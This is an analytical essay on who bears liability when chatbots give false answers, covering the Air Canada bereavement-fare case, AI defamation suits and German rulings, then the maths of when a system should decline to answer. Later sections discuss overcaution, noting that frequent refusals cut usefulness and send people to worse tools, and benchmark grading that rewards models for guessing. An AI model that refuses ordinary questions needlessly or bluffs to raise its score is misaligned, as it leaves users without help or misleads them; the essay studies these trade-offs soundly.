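Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the reply from a screenshot. According to the reply, passengers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate by completing a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

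The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel. According to that page, the airline did not accept requests from people who had completed their journey.

Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the two discussed claiming the reduced fare afterwards. Moffatt bought a one-way ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38, then applied for the refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

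Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the reply may well have been stored text that someone at the airline had written. The tribunal's reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot produced the reply.

### How the tribunal reasoned

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that five things were more likely than not: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was inaccurate or misleading, it was negligent in making the statement, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that reliance caused a loss.

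Rivers found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer. The airline therefore had to take reasonable care to give customers accurate information. The chatbot's statement was misleading because it contradicted the airline's own page.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on it.

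The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He therefore found that the airline had been careless and that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable.

This reply is convincing because both statements came from the same company. A customer who opened the link would have had two conflicting rules and nothing to show which applied. A very cautious customer might then have called to ask, but the law requires only reasonable reliance.

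On the last point, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. He awarded the difference between the price paid and the reduced fare, including taxes and charges, which he calculated as $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. His calculation contains two $10 errors. The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, not $1,630.36, and the discounted outbound flight would have cost $464.23, not $474.23, so Moffatt received $20 too little.

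The decision does not bind other courts. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* ranks the tribunal alongside Ontario's Small Claims Court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It sent an employee to represent it, relied on contract terms without producing them, and offered little evidence that it had taken care with the chatbot. A company that could show how it tested its chatbot, or point to a clear term the customer had accepted, would have a better chance of defeating a similar claim.

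### When the answer is about someone else

Suppose Moffatt had asked ChatGPT the same question and received the same wrong answer. The statement would then have come from OpenAI, which did not sell the ticket, rather than from Air Canada, which did. A court might still find that OpenAI owed a duty of care, particularly to a paying subscriber, but it could not simply copy Rivers's reasoning.

Reasonable care would also mean something different for OpenAI. Air Canada sets its own refund rules, so it can always check whether its chatbot describes them correctly. OpenAI cannot confirm the policies of every airline, let alone every fact a user might ask about. Because no company can guarantee every reply, a court would probably look at how OpenAI tests its system and how it handles known errors.

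The argument about the link would be much stronger if the answer had come from another company's chatbot. An airline's own page is better evidence of its policy than another company's summary, so a user who ignored the page would find it harder to argue that relying on the summary was reasonable.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a pending case involving a general assistant. The pastor says that inaccurate medical advice delayed him from seeking care, and that the delay ended in a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Showing that the advice was wrong may not be enough, because OpenAI can dispute whether he would otherwise have gone to a doctor sooner.

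### Defamation suits in the United States

Many of the lawsuits over false AI answers come from the people the answers describe. These people did not ask the question, and checking the reply would not protect them, because the harm comes from what others believe.

American websites are usually not liable for what other people post on them, under a law known as Section 230. In *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Volokh and Bambauer explain why Section 230 does not protect text that a company's own AI generates. Public figures who sue must still prove "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Other people can often win by proving only negligence.

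OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in May 2025. According to the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the evidence confirmed that OpenAI had warned its user about accuracy, and the Georgia court concluded that a reasonable reader in that situation would not have believed the false output. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed the system as a research tool while knowing it could make things up, but he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this particular output would probably be false.

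Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, has got further with his lawsuit against Google. His complaint lists 22 statements from Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the answers. The judge refused on 24 July 2026. The court had no evidence of how prominent the warnings were, what they said or whether people asking about Starbuck saw them.

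Starbuck also says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared. That could matter more than the warnings, because a general notice that some answers will be wrong does not excuse a company that knows about a specific false accusation and leaves it in place.

The ruling is only a first step, because Delaware courts ask at this stage whether a claim could possibly succeed. The judge even accepted, for now, output from a Google AI tool indicating that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Starbuck's earlier case against Meta ended in a settlement, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025).

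A federal case in Illinois concerns a Google AI Overview about James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 the overview stated that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say so. The legal news service Mealey's (2026) reported that Google told the judge in January 2026 that, because of their disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts.

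The judge let part of the case go ahead in September, and held that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed a new version of his complaint on 14 October. The new version adds statements from as late as 28 September 2026, sixteen months after he says he first complained. Google had not replied by mid-October, and no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

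Businesses have sued too. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says an overview wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. The attorney general was suing other companies.

### Two German courts

The German ruling against Google reported in June 2026 was issued on 28 May. When someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, Google's AI overview began with "Yes". It then described subscription traps and linked the publisher to companies with which it had no connection. The publisher and its subsidiary asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop repeating these statements, rather than damages.

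LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court, held that the overview was Google's own statement. Google's system had reworded and rearranged the material and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publisher. The court prohibited most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Under the German rule it applied, the publishers did not have to prove that Google was negligent.

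Google argued that users knew AI answers needed checking and could compare the overview with its linked sources. The judges accepted that users might be able to do this, but held that whoever makes a false statement is normally still liable even if others could disprove it through further research. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, since German law already protects people from false headlines that make sense without the article inside. They added that the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link.

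That last argument also weakens the position Google took in Illinois. A warning strong enough to stop readers from treating AI Overviews as factual would remove most of the reason for reading them.

Google called the errors narrow and specific and said it would appeal. A regional court in Berlin had already taken a different view on 1 June 2026, when it rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. It reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the Berlin view reflects AI search more closely. But the Berlin court was deciding a different legal question, whether a summary was the operator's own commercial communication. An operator could be responsible for a false accusation in a summary even if the summary was not its own commercial communication.

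### Whether wrong information is a defective product

European product liability law lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided whether that law covered bad advice in a newspaper. An Austrian paper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction.

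The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the fault was in the advice, which the court treated as a service, and not in the printed copy itself. The reader could still bring other claims under national law, such as negligence.

The European Union has replaced the 1985 directive that the court had applied. The new one, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. But its preamble excludes information as such, for example the content of media files and e-books.

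A chatbot's reply doesn't fit either description neatly. If a chatbot repeated the horseradish tip, its provider could argue that the reply is like the newspaper's text and that the directive doesn't cover it. The injured user could answer that the reply is the output of software that failed to work safely. The user's argument seems stronger for a product sold to give health advice, because giving safe advice is its main function, but the courts haven't decided the question yet.

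Even on the wider reading, the directive would not help most of the people in this section. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Neither Moffatt's overpaid fare nor damage to a publisher's reputation would qualify. A European patient harmed in the way the Florida pastor describes might have a claim. If the software's complexity made a defect too hard to prove, a court could presume there was one.

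### What "AI can make mistakes" achieves

The legal effect of a disclaimer depends on the claim. In an American defamation case, a disclaimer can help the company show that readers would not have taken the answer as fact, or that it did not act with malice, as it did in *Walters*. But the company must prove what the user saw, and the disclaimer helps less once someone has reported the error.

In a case like Moffatt's, a warning would affect whether the customer's reliance was reasonable. The decision doesn't mention one. "AI can make mistakes" would probably not have helped Air Canada much, because it gives customers no reason to doubt one refund rule more than any other. A notice beside the reply telling customers to check the bereavement page before booking would have been a much better defence, and more useful to Moffatt.

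The Munich judges noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so they did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have changed the outcome. Their reasoning about links suggests a warning might not have been enough. Under the new product liability directive, a company cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, and a warning alone does not make a defective product safe.

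A disclaimer is weakest as a defence against someone who never saw it. Keene and the Munich publishers, for example, did not agree to any terms when strangers searched for their names.

### Who should do the checking

The best reason to place the duty to check on providers is that they can check once for everybody. Air Canada could have compared its chatbot's reply with its bereavement page in a few minutes. Thousands of customers would each have had to make the same comparison, and few people open the sources. Providers also choose how the system works and profit from it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that American courts should hold providers responsible for the harm their chatbots cause.

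Software could do much of this checking. In the Air Canada and Munich cases, the answer did not match a page it linked to, and Keene alleges the same mismatch with Wikipedia. Software could have flagged all three. Xu and colleagues' study of AI Overviews shows that such checks work on a large scale, though they make mistakes and cannot catch an answer that accurately repeats false information from a page.

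But users know things that a provider does not. A passenger knows that a $1,600 purchase depends on the reply, and a patient knows their own age and medical history. Some users also pass the answer on. In *Defamation in the AI Age*, Lambert (2025) imagines a reporter who asks an AI tool about a college football player and, without checking, prints its claim that he was arrested for drink-driving, when in fact another player was arrested. The reporter has a professional duty to verify the claim, whatever the provider did, and has spread the error to the public by printing it.

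Too much liability could also make direct answers less useful. Grünecker warns that treating every reply as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. A company that feared lawsuits might refuse to answer questions about named people or symptoms, including ones it would usually answer correctly. Those refusals would be worthwhile only if the wrong answers they prevented would have done more harm than the correct ones would have done good.

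One compromise is to require a provider to investigate once someone reports an error. The Munich court held that after a complaint, Google must compare the overview with its sources, even if the error is not obvious. It did not decide whether Google had to check earlier, because the publishers had already complained. A duty to check after a complaint is specific, and a provider can meet it without knowing every fact in advance. It suits general assistants better than a chatbot that answers questions about a company's own policies, because the company can reasonably check that chatbot before any customer relies on it.

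The rule does not protect people harmed before the first complaint, and it works only if complaints reach someone who can act on them. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by post and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

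## How sure a system should be before it answers

A provider can wait for complaints about wrong answers, or it can build a system that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Such a system will also withhold some answers that would have been right. How readily it should decline depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on where people turn when they get no answer.

### A model that quoted its evidence

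*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system from the AI company DeepMind that could decline to answer. GopherCite sent each question to Google Search and wrote up to 64 candidate answers from the pages it found, each with a word-for-word quotation from one page. A second model, trained on 33,242 pairs of answers that people had compared, then scored the candidates. GopherCite showed the one with the highest score, or "I don't know" if that score fell below a set threshold.

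Paid raters judged whether each of GopherCite's answers was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. When GopherCite answered every question, 80% of its answers to short factual questions met both criteria, as did 67% of its answers to questions that asked for an explanation. When it declined 30% of the questions, these shares rose to more than 90% and 80%. The tests were small, with 115 factual questions and 121 that asked for an explanation.

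These percentages don't show how many good answers GopherCite gave up by declining. When it answered every factual question, it gave 80 good answers and 20 bad ones per 100 questions. When it answered only the best 70, it gave about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so it avoided about 13 bad answers and gave up about 17 good ones. On the explanations, it avoided about 19 bad answers and gave up 11 good ones. Declining factual questions at this rate is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good.

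Menick and colleagues warned that a supported answer is not necessarily true. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative, barely above the 21.2% for the underlying model without quotations. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote a source has little to quote for the true answer.

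Declining more often would not reliably have prevented false answers. The scoring model predicted whether people would find an answer well supported, and it was given only the quoted part of the page. A threshold on its score removes answers with weak evidence but lets through a false answer with a convincing quotation.

### Taking points off for wrong answers

GopherCite's developers trained it to answer every question and added the threshold afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models discourages them from ever declining to answer. Three of the paper's four authors were at OpenAI.

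Some wrong answers come from the first stage of a model's training. A model can learn spelling from patterns across many examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, and some appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear just once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to decline such questions. However, most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

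They propose stating a confidence level, *t*, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, wrong answers cost 9 |
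|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Under ordinary grading, answering scores higher than declining in every row. With the penalty, a model that is 80% sure loses a point on average by answering.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. According to the paper, this incentive does not ensure that a model can estimate its own chance of being right. The rule is still needed when a model can search the web because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing conclusive.

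In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed how ordinary grading can make a useful safeguard look harmful. They gave four models the SimpleQA questions that Oumi also used to test AI Overviews. Each model answered once in one condition, and in the other it answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. The percentages below follow from the scores they report.

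| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after comparing two | Wrong, after comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The comparison lowered the share of right answers for all four models, but it also reduced wrong answers. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, while GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. If each wrong answer loses even one point, all four models score higher with the comparison than without it. A developer who looked only at the share of right answers would miss this improvement and reject the comparison.

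The researchers also told the models the penalty for a wrong answer. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the comparison, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

### How often current models decline

Those four models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs a factual recall test that deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the same reason for this scoring as Kalai and colleagues do, that almost all other tests of this kind reward a model for attempting every question. Scores run from −100 to 100. In November 2025 only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The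 Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. The improvement is probably larger than these scores suggest, because the company removed questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right. Since the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. With Kalai and colleagues' 9-point penalty for wrong answers, it would average 0.79 − 9 × 0.12, or about −0.29 points per question, which is worse than never answering. The model might decline more often if the question stated the penalty.

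Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium setting, is far more cautious. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered only 4% wrongly. But its overall score is at most 64, so it got at most about 66% of the questions right. If it got 60% right and 1.6% wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 would be the better choice when a wrong answer does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Otherwise, Gemini 4 Carbon would be better.

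A system's factual knowledge is separate from its ability to decline at the right time. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had more factual knowledge than its peers but gave more wrong answers and declined less often, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama declined more often and gave false descriptions of 30% of the subjects, compared with 59% for Gemma.

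In the spring of 2026, a model's stated confidence was still a poor guide to whether its answer was right. *Humanity's Last Exam* contains 2,500 expert-level questions, and models report how confident they are in each answer. A table from May 2026 gives each model's calibration error, which measures how far its stated confidence was from the share of questions it got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 46% of the questions with an error of 51 points, GPT-5.4 Pro on 44% with an error of 38, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 36% with an error of 47. Some weaker models had errors of nearly 80 points. Stated confidence may be more accurate on everyday questions, where users need it less.

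### Right once and right every time

One correct reply does not show that a model will answer the same question correctly again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in each group test the same skill with small changes of wording or detail. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without web search or other tools.

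The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer every question in a group of four correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
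| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some fall is inevitable, since one failure in 16 is enough to fail a group. It matters to users whether the failures are random or repeated. On average across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. For GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all the errors came from such questions. Its chance of being right at least once in four tries was 97.9%, almost the same as on a single try, so asking it again would hardly ever have revealed a mistake.

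This weakens the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested. Comparing two answers from the same model exposes an error only if they differ, and the best model's answers here seldom did. Asking a second model may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial reasoning question. A second model is more likely to help with obscure facts, since the three newer models that misidentified Monica's vehicle in the film questions each gave a different answer.

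Getting three versions of a question right also didn't guarantee getting the fourth right. Among the 12 best models, most groups of questions with any failures had them on just one question. Trying a chatbot on a few similar questions is therefore a weaker guide to its next answer than it may seem. The models also rarely signalled trouble. They declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong tries, as counted by a language model.

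The figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Mistakes in reading images also caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only groups, the nine best models were right on all 16 tries 83% to 97% of the time. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right in one attempt, less than Claude Fable 5.2 scored on the full set.

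### When the time saved is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty for an error would ideally reflect the harm it causes, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. However, individual users often know roughly what is at stake and can use that to choose between a direct answer and link-based search.

Let *e* be the chance of ending up wrong after a direct answer and *e*₀ the chance after link-based search. Let *s* be the value of the time that the direct answer saves and *H* the cost of acting on an error. The direct answer costs *eH* in errors on average. Link-based search costs *e*₀*H* in errors plus *s* in time. The direct answer is therefore better when

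(*e* − *e*₀)*H* < *s*.

People who used a language model to choose a car saved 1.8 minutes per task, which is worth $0.60 at $20 an hour. If acting on an error costs $10, the direct answer can be wrong 6 percentage points more often than search and still be the better choice, because 0.60/10 = 0.06. If an error costs $1,000, the margin shrinks to 0.06 percentage points, or 6 extra errors in 10,000 questions.

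Only the difference between the two error rates matters. ChatGPT users in the smartphone and theme park experiment were both faster and more often right than Google users. When this happens, the left side of the inequality is negative, and the direct answer is better no matter how large *H* is.

The same reasoning shows how sure a system should be before it answers. If it declines and the user searches instead, the user ends up wrong with probability *e*₀. Answering is better as long as the system's own chance of error is below *e*₀ + *s*/*H*, so the confidence it needs is

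*t* = 1 − *e*₀ − *s*/*H*.

Suppose link-based search would leave the user wrong 5% of the time. The system should then answer if it is more than 89% sure with $10 at stake, or more than 94.9% sure with $1,000 at stake. The threshold would not exceed 95%, however high the stakes, because declining sends the user to a search that is wrong 5% of the time. If the user would otherwise consult a source that is wrong once in 1,000 times, the threshold for high stakes rises to about 99.9%.

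Kalai and colleagues' scoring gives 0 points for declining to answer, whatever the user does next. That is reasonable for comparing models on a benchmark, but a company choosing a threshold for its product also needs to know how well people manage without an answer. Questions that a model is unsure about are probably also harder than average for people to search for, which lowers the threshold for answering them.

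Users can also take the direct answer and then check it. If a check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors, it saves *edH* on average, so it pays when

*edH* > *c*.

This assumes that the person can correct any error they catch and doesn't reject right answers by mistake. The share of errors they catch can be close to zero, as it seems to have been in the experiment on warm and neutral chatbots.

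### A film date, a refund rule and a drug dose

The table applies both tests to three questions. The costs and the shares of errors caught are rough assumptions, with time again valued at $20 an hour.

| | Film date | Refund rule | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting on an error (*H*) | $1 | $650 | $100,000 |
| Extra errors that $0.60 of saved time can justify | 60 in 100 | 9 in 10,000 | 6 in a million |
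| Possible check | Search for 20 seconds | Read the company's page for 2 minutes | Read the leaflet for 1 minute |
| Cost of the check (*c*) | $0.11 | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| The check pays if answers are wrong more often than | 12 in 100 | 13 in 10,000 | 4 in a million |

Someone who wonders when a film came out is better off accepting the direct answer without checking it. Oumi found AI Overviews wrong on 9% of difficult trivia questions, and even that rate is too low to justify a 20-second check when a mistake costs a dollar. But if a critic is about to print the date and an error would cost $50, the check is worthwhile when more than about one in 400 answers is wrong.

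Jake Moffatt lost about $650 by relying on Air Canada's chatbot for the refund rule. Spending two minutes checking the airline's own page would be worth it even if the chatbot gave the right rule 99.8% of the time. If the page contradicts the chatbot, the customer still has to find out which is right, but a 20-minute phone call, at $6.67, is cheap compared with the fare.

A wrong drug dose is often harmless and occasionally fatal, so the $100,000 figure is an average that is hard to estimate. The conclusion barely depends on that figure, because even at $1,000, reading the leaflet would still be worthwhile at an error rate of 4 in 10,000. At $100,000, a tester could not realistically show that a chatbot is safe enough to make the leaflet unnecessary. To be confident that the error rate was below 6 in a million, the tester would need the chatbot to answer about 500,000 dose questions in a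 row without a mistake.

Users also can't count on a chatbot to decline risky medical questions. BMJ (2026) reported an audit of five chatbots in which only two of 250 health questions were refused, both by Meta AI, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list of references. The researchers wrote the questions to provoke bad answers, so the audit may overstate how often problems occur. The leaflet also has limits, because it gives the usual dose, which may be wrong for someone who has liver disease or takes another prescription drug. A pharmacist who asks about both will catch errors that someone relying on the leaflet would miss.

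### Unknown error rates and harm to others

Users don't know the error rate *e*, but they often don't need a precise figure. For the film question, it doesn't matter whether 3% or 9% of answers are wrong, and any plausible rate justifies checking a dose. The rate matters in cases between these, such as a $30 purchase or a train time, where it affects the decision whether to check. Users would then need an error rate for that kind of question, because an average over all subjects can mislead. The rate should also count people who end up wrong even though the model was right, as many did in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots.

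Users may misjudge *H* as well. Someone who has bleeding around the brain but thinks it is a migraine will see little at stake in the answer. A system can sometimes correct for this by treating whole subjects, such as chest pain or medicines in pregnancy, as high-stakes whatever the user says.

The calculation also fails as a guide to behaviour when the harm falls on someone else. A person who reads a false accusation about a stranger loses nothing by believing it, so *H* is close to zero for that reader and even a minute of checking isn't worthwhile. The harm to the stranger may be enormous. The inequality still holds if *H* includes everyone's losses, but the reader has no reason to include them. Liability rules can make the provider pay for the harm its errors cause, which gives it a reason to check.

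In simple cases, the calculation holds however many people receive the answer, because the time saved and the harm both grow with the number of users. If a million people each lose a dollar, the total loss is the same whether they relied on the same wrong date or on different ones. But some harms grow faster than the number of people who believe the error. A false report that a bank is failing does little damage if one customer believes it but could start a run if thousands do. People who search for themselves make more varied mistakes and can correct one another, while those who all read the same wrong answer cannot. *H* should be higher for questions where an error could cause this kind of harm.

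Suppose 10,000 people ask for the same film date, 9% of such answers are wrong, and each wrong answer costs the user $1. If the provider can check the answer once for everybody for $50, and the check catches 90% of errors, the expected saving is 10,000 × 0.09 × 0.9 × $1 = $810. The provider should therefore pay for the check, even though it wouldn't be worth 20 seconds of any single user's time.

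Refusals can also do harm, by sending people to worse tools. *KGHaluBench* found that GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions, and warns that declining too often severely limits a model's usefulness. Axios noted that web access and fewer refusals, the changes behind NewsGuard's worse results in 2025, also made chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts. In the formula for *t*, a high *e*₀ lowers the confidence a system needs before it answers. If people would otherwise choose wrongly half the time, as they did about symptoms in the Oxford trial, an answer that is 80% likely to be right is a clear improvement.

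A system that declines to answer can still help the user. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the reply explains where to find reliable information. For the dose question, the reply could name the section of the leaflet to read. Kalai and colleagues mention other options, such as leaving out a doubtful detail, asking the user a question or giving a less exact answer. For example, a system could correctly say that Kalai's birthday is "sometime in autumn" instead of guessing "September 30".

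A commercial problem remains. If one chatbot declines to answer and its competitor always answers, some users will prefer the competitor, especially if they rarely discover its mistakes. Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School, said in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) that companies have no real incentive to show how confident their models are. He said that "accuracy costs money" while "being helpful drives adoption."

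### Checks by the system, by users and by outside auditors

A check that runs before the answer appears protects everyone who asks, including people who would never check for themselves. It can be as simple as letting the model reason for longer. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 tries right in 74.3% of the groups in *Humanity's First Exam* at its low setting and in 92.4% at its highest. More reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more on mathematics and rule-following, where its result rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, than on reading images, where it rose from 66.8% to 69.9%. Comparing two answers catches other errors, and so does checking each claim against its source. None of these methods can detect a mistake that the model repeats every time and that its sources share. The system also usually doesn't know what the user will do with the answer.

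Users know what is at stake and whether the answer fits their situation, and they can check it against something independent of the model, such as a medicine leaflet or a person who has seen the film. The main drawback is the time this takes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saved. If every answer saves 1.8 minutes and every check takes as long, a user who checks everything saves no time, so checking has to be selective to be worthwhile.

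Axios also warns that if AI becomes accurate enough, people might stop checking altogether. That can increase the number of errors they act on and still leave them better off. Suppose an error costs $20, and a check costs $0.60 and catches 80% of errors. Checking saves money when more than 3.75% of answers are wrong. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, a sensible user checks every answer and acts on an error 1% of the time, at a total cost of $0.80 per question. If the error rate falls to 2%, the same user stops checking and acts on twice as many errors, but the cost per question falls to $0.40. The danger is that people also stop checking when an error would cost far more than $20.

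Outside audits can give users the error rates they lack, provided the audits report results by subject. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the day's news in February 2026. Many scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, but accuracy was much lower in Hindi and fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. A Hindi speaker who relied on the overall figure would check too few of the answers.

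Audits often measure something other than *e*. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. The study also gives a 90% failure rate, but this combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources, so it is a poor measure of how often a voter would be given a wrong fact. The 36% may also include errors in details that the voter did not ask about.

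An audit should also show how often a system declines to answer, since a system that never answers makes no errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends publishing the share of questions declined beside the accuracy, together with a test of whether the system's stated confidence matches its results. With all three, a company could choose a model that suits the stakes, and a user could tell whether answers marked "90% sure" are right about 90% of the time.

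Audits take time, and a provider may have changed the model by the time the results appear. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) partly solves this by repeating its test every three months, but each round covers only ten false claims. That may be enough to notice a large change in how a chatbot handles propaganda, but it is too few to measure the small error rates that matter for expensive decisions. A chatbot that answered 250 audit questions without a mistake could still be wrong about 1% of the time, which is nearly ten times the error rate at which reading the airline's refund page becomes worthwhile.
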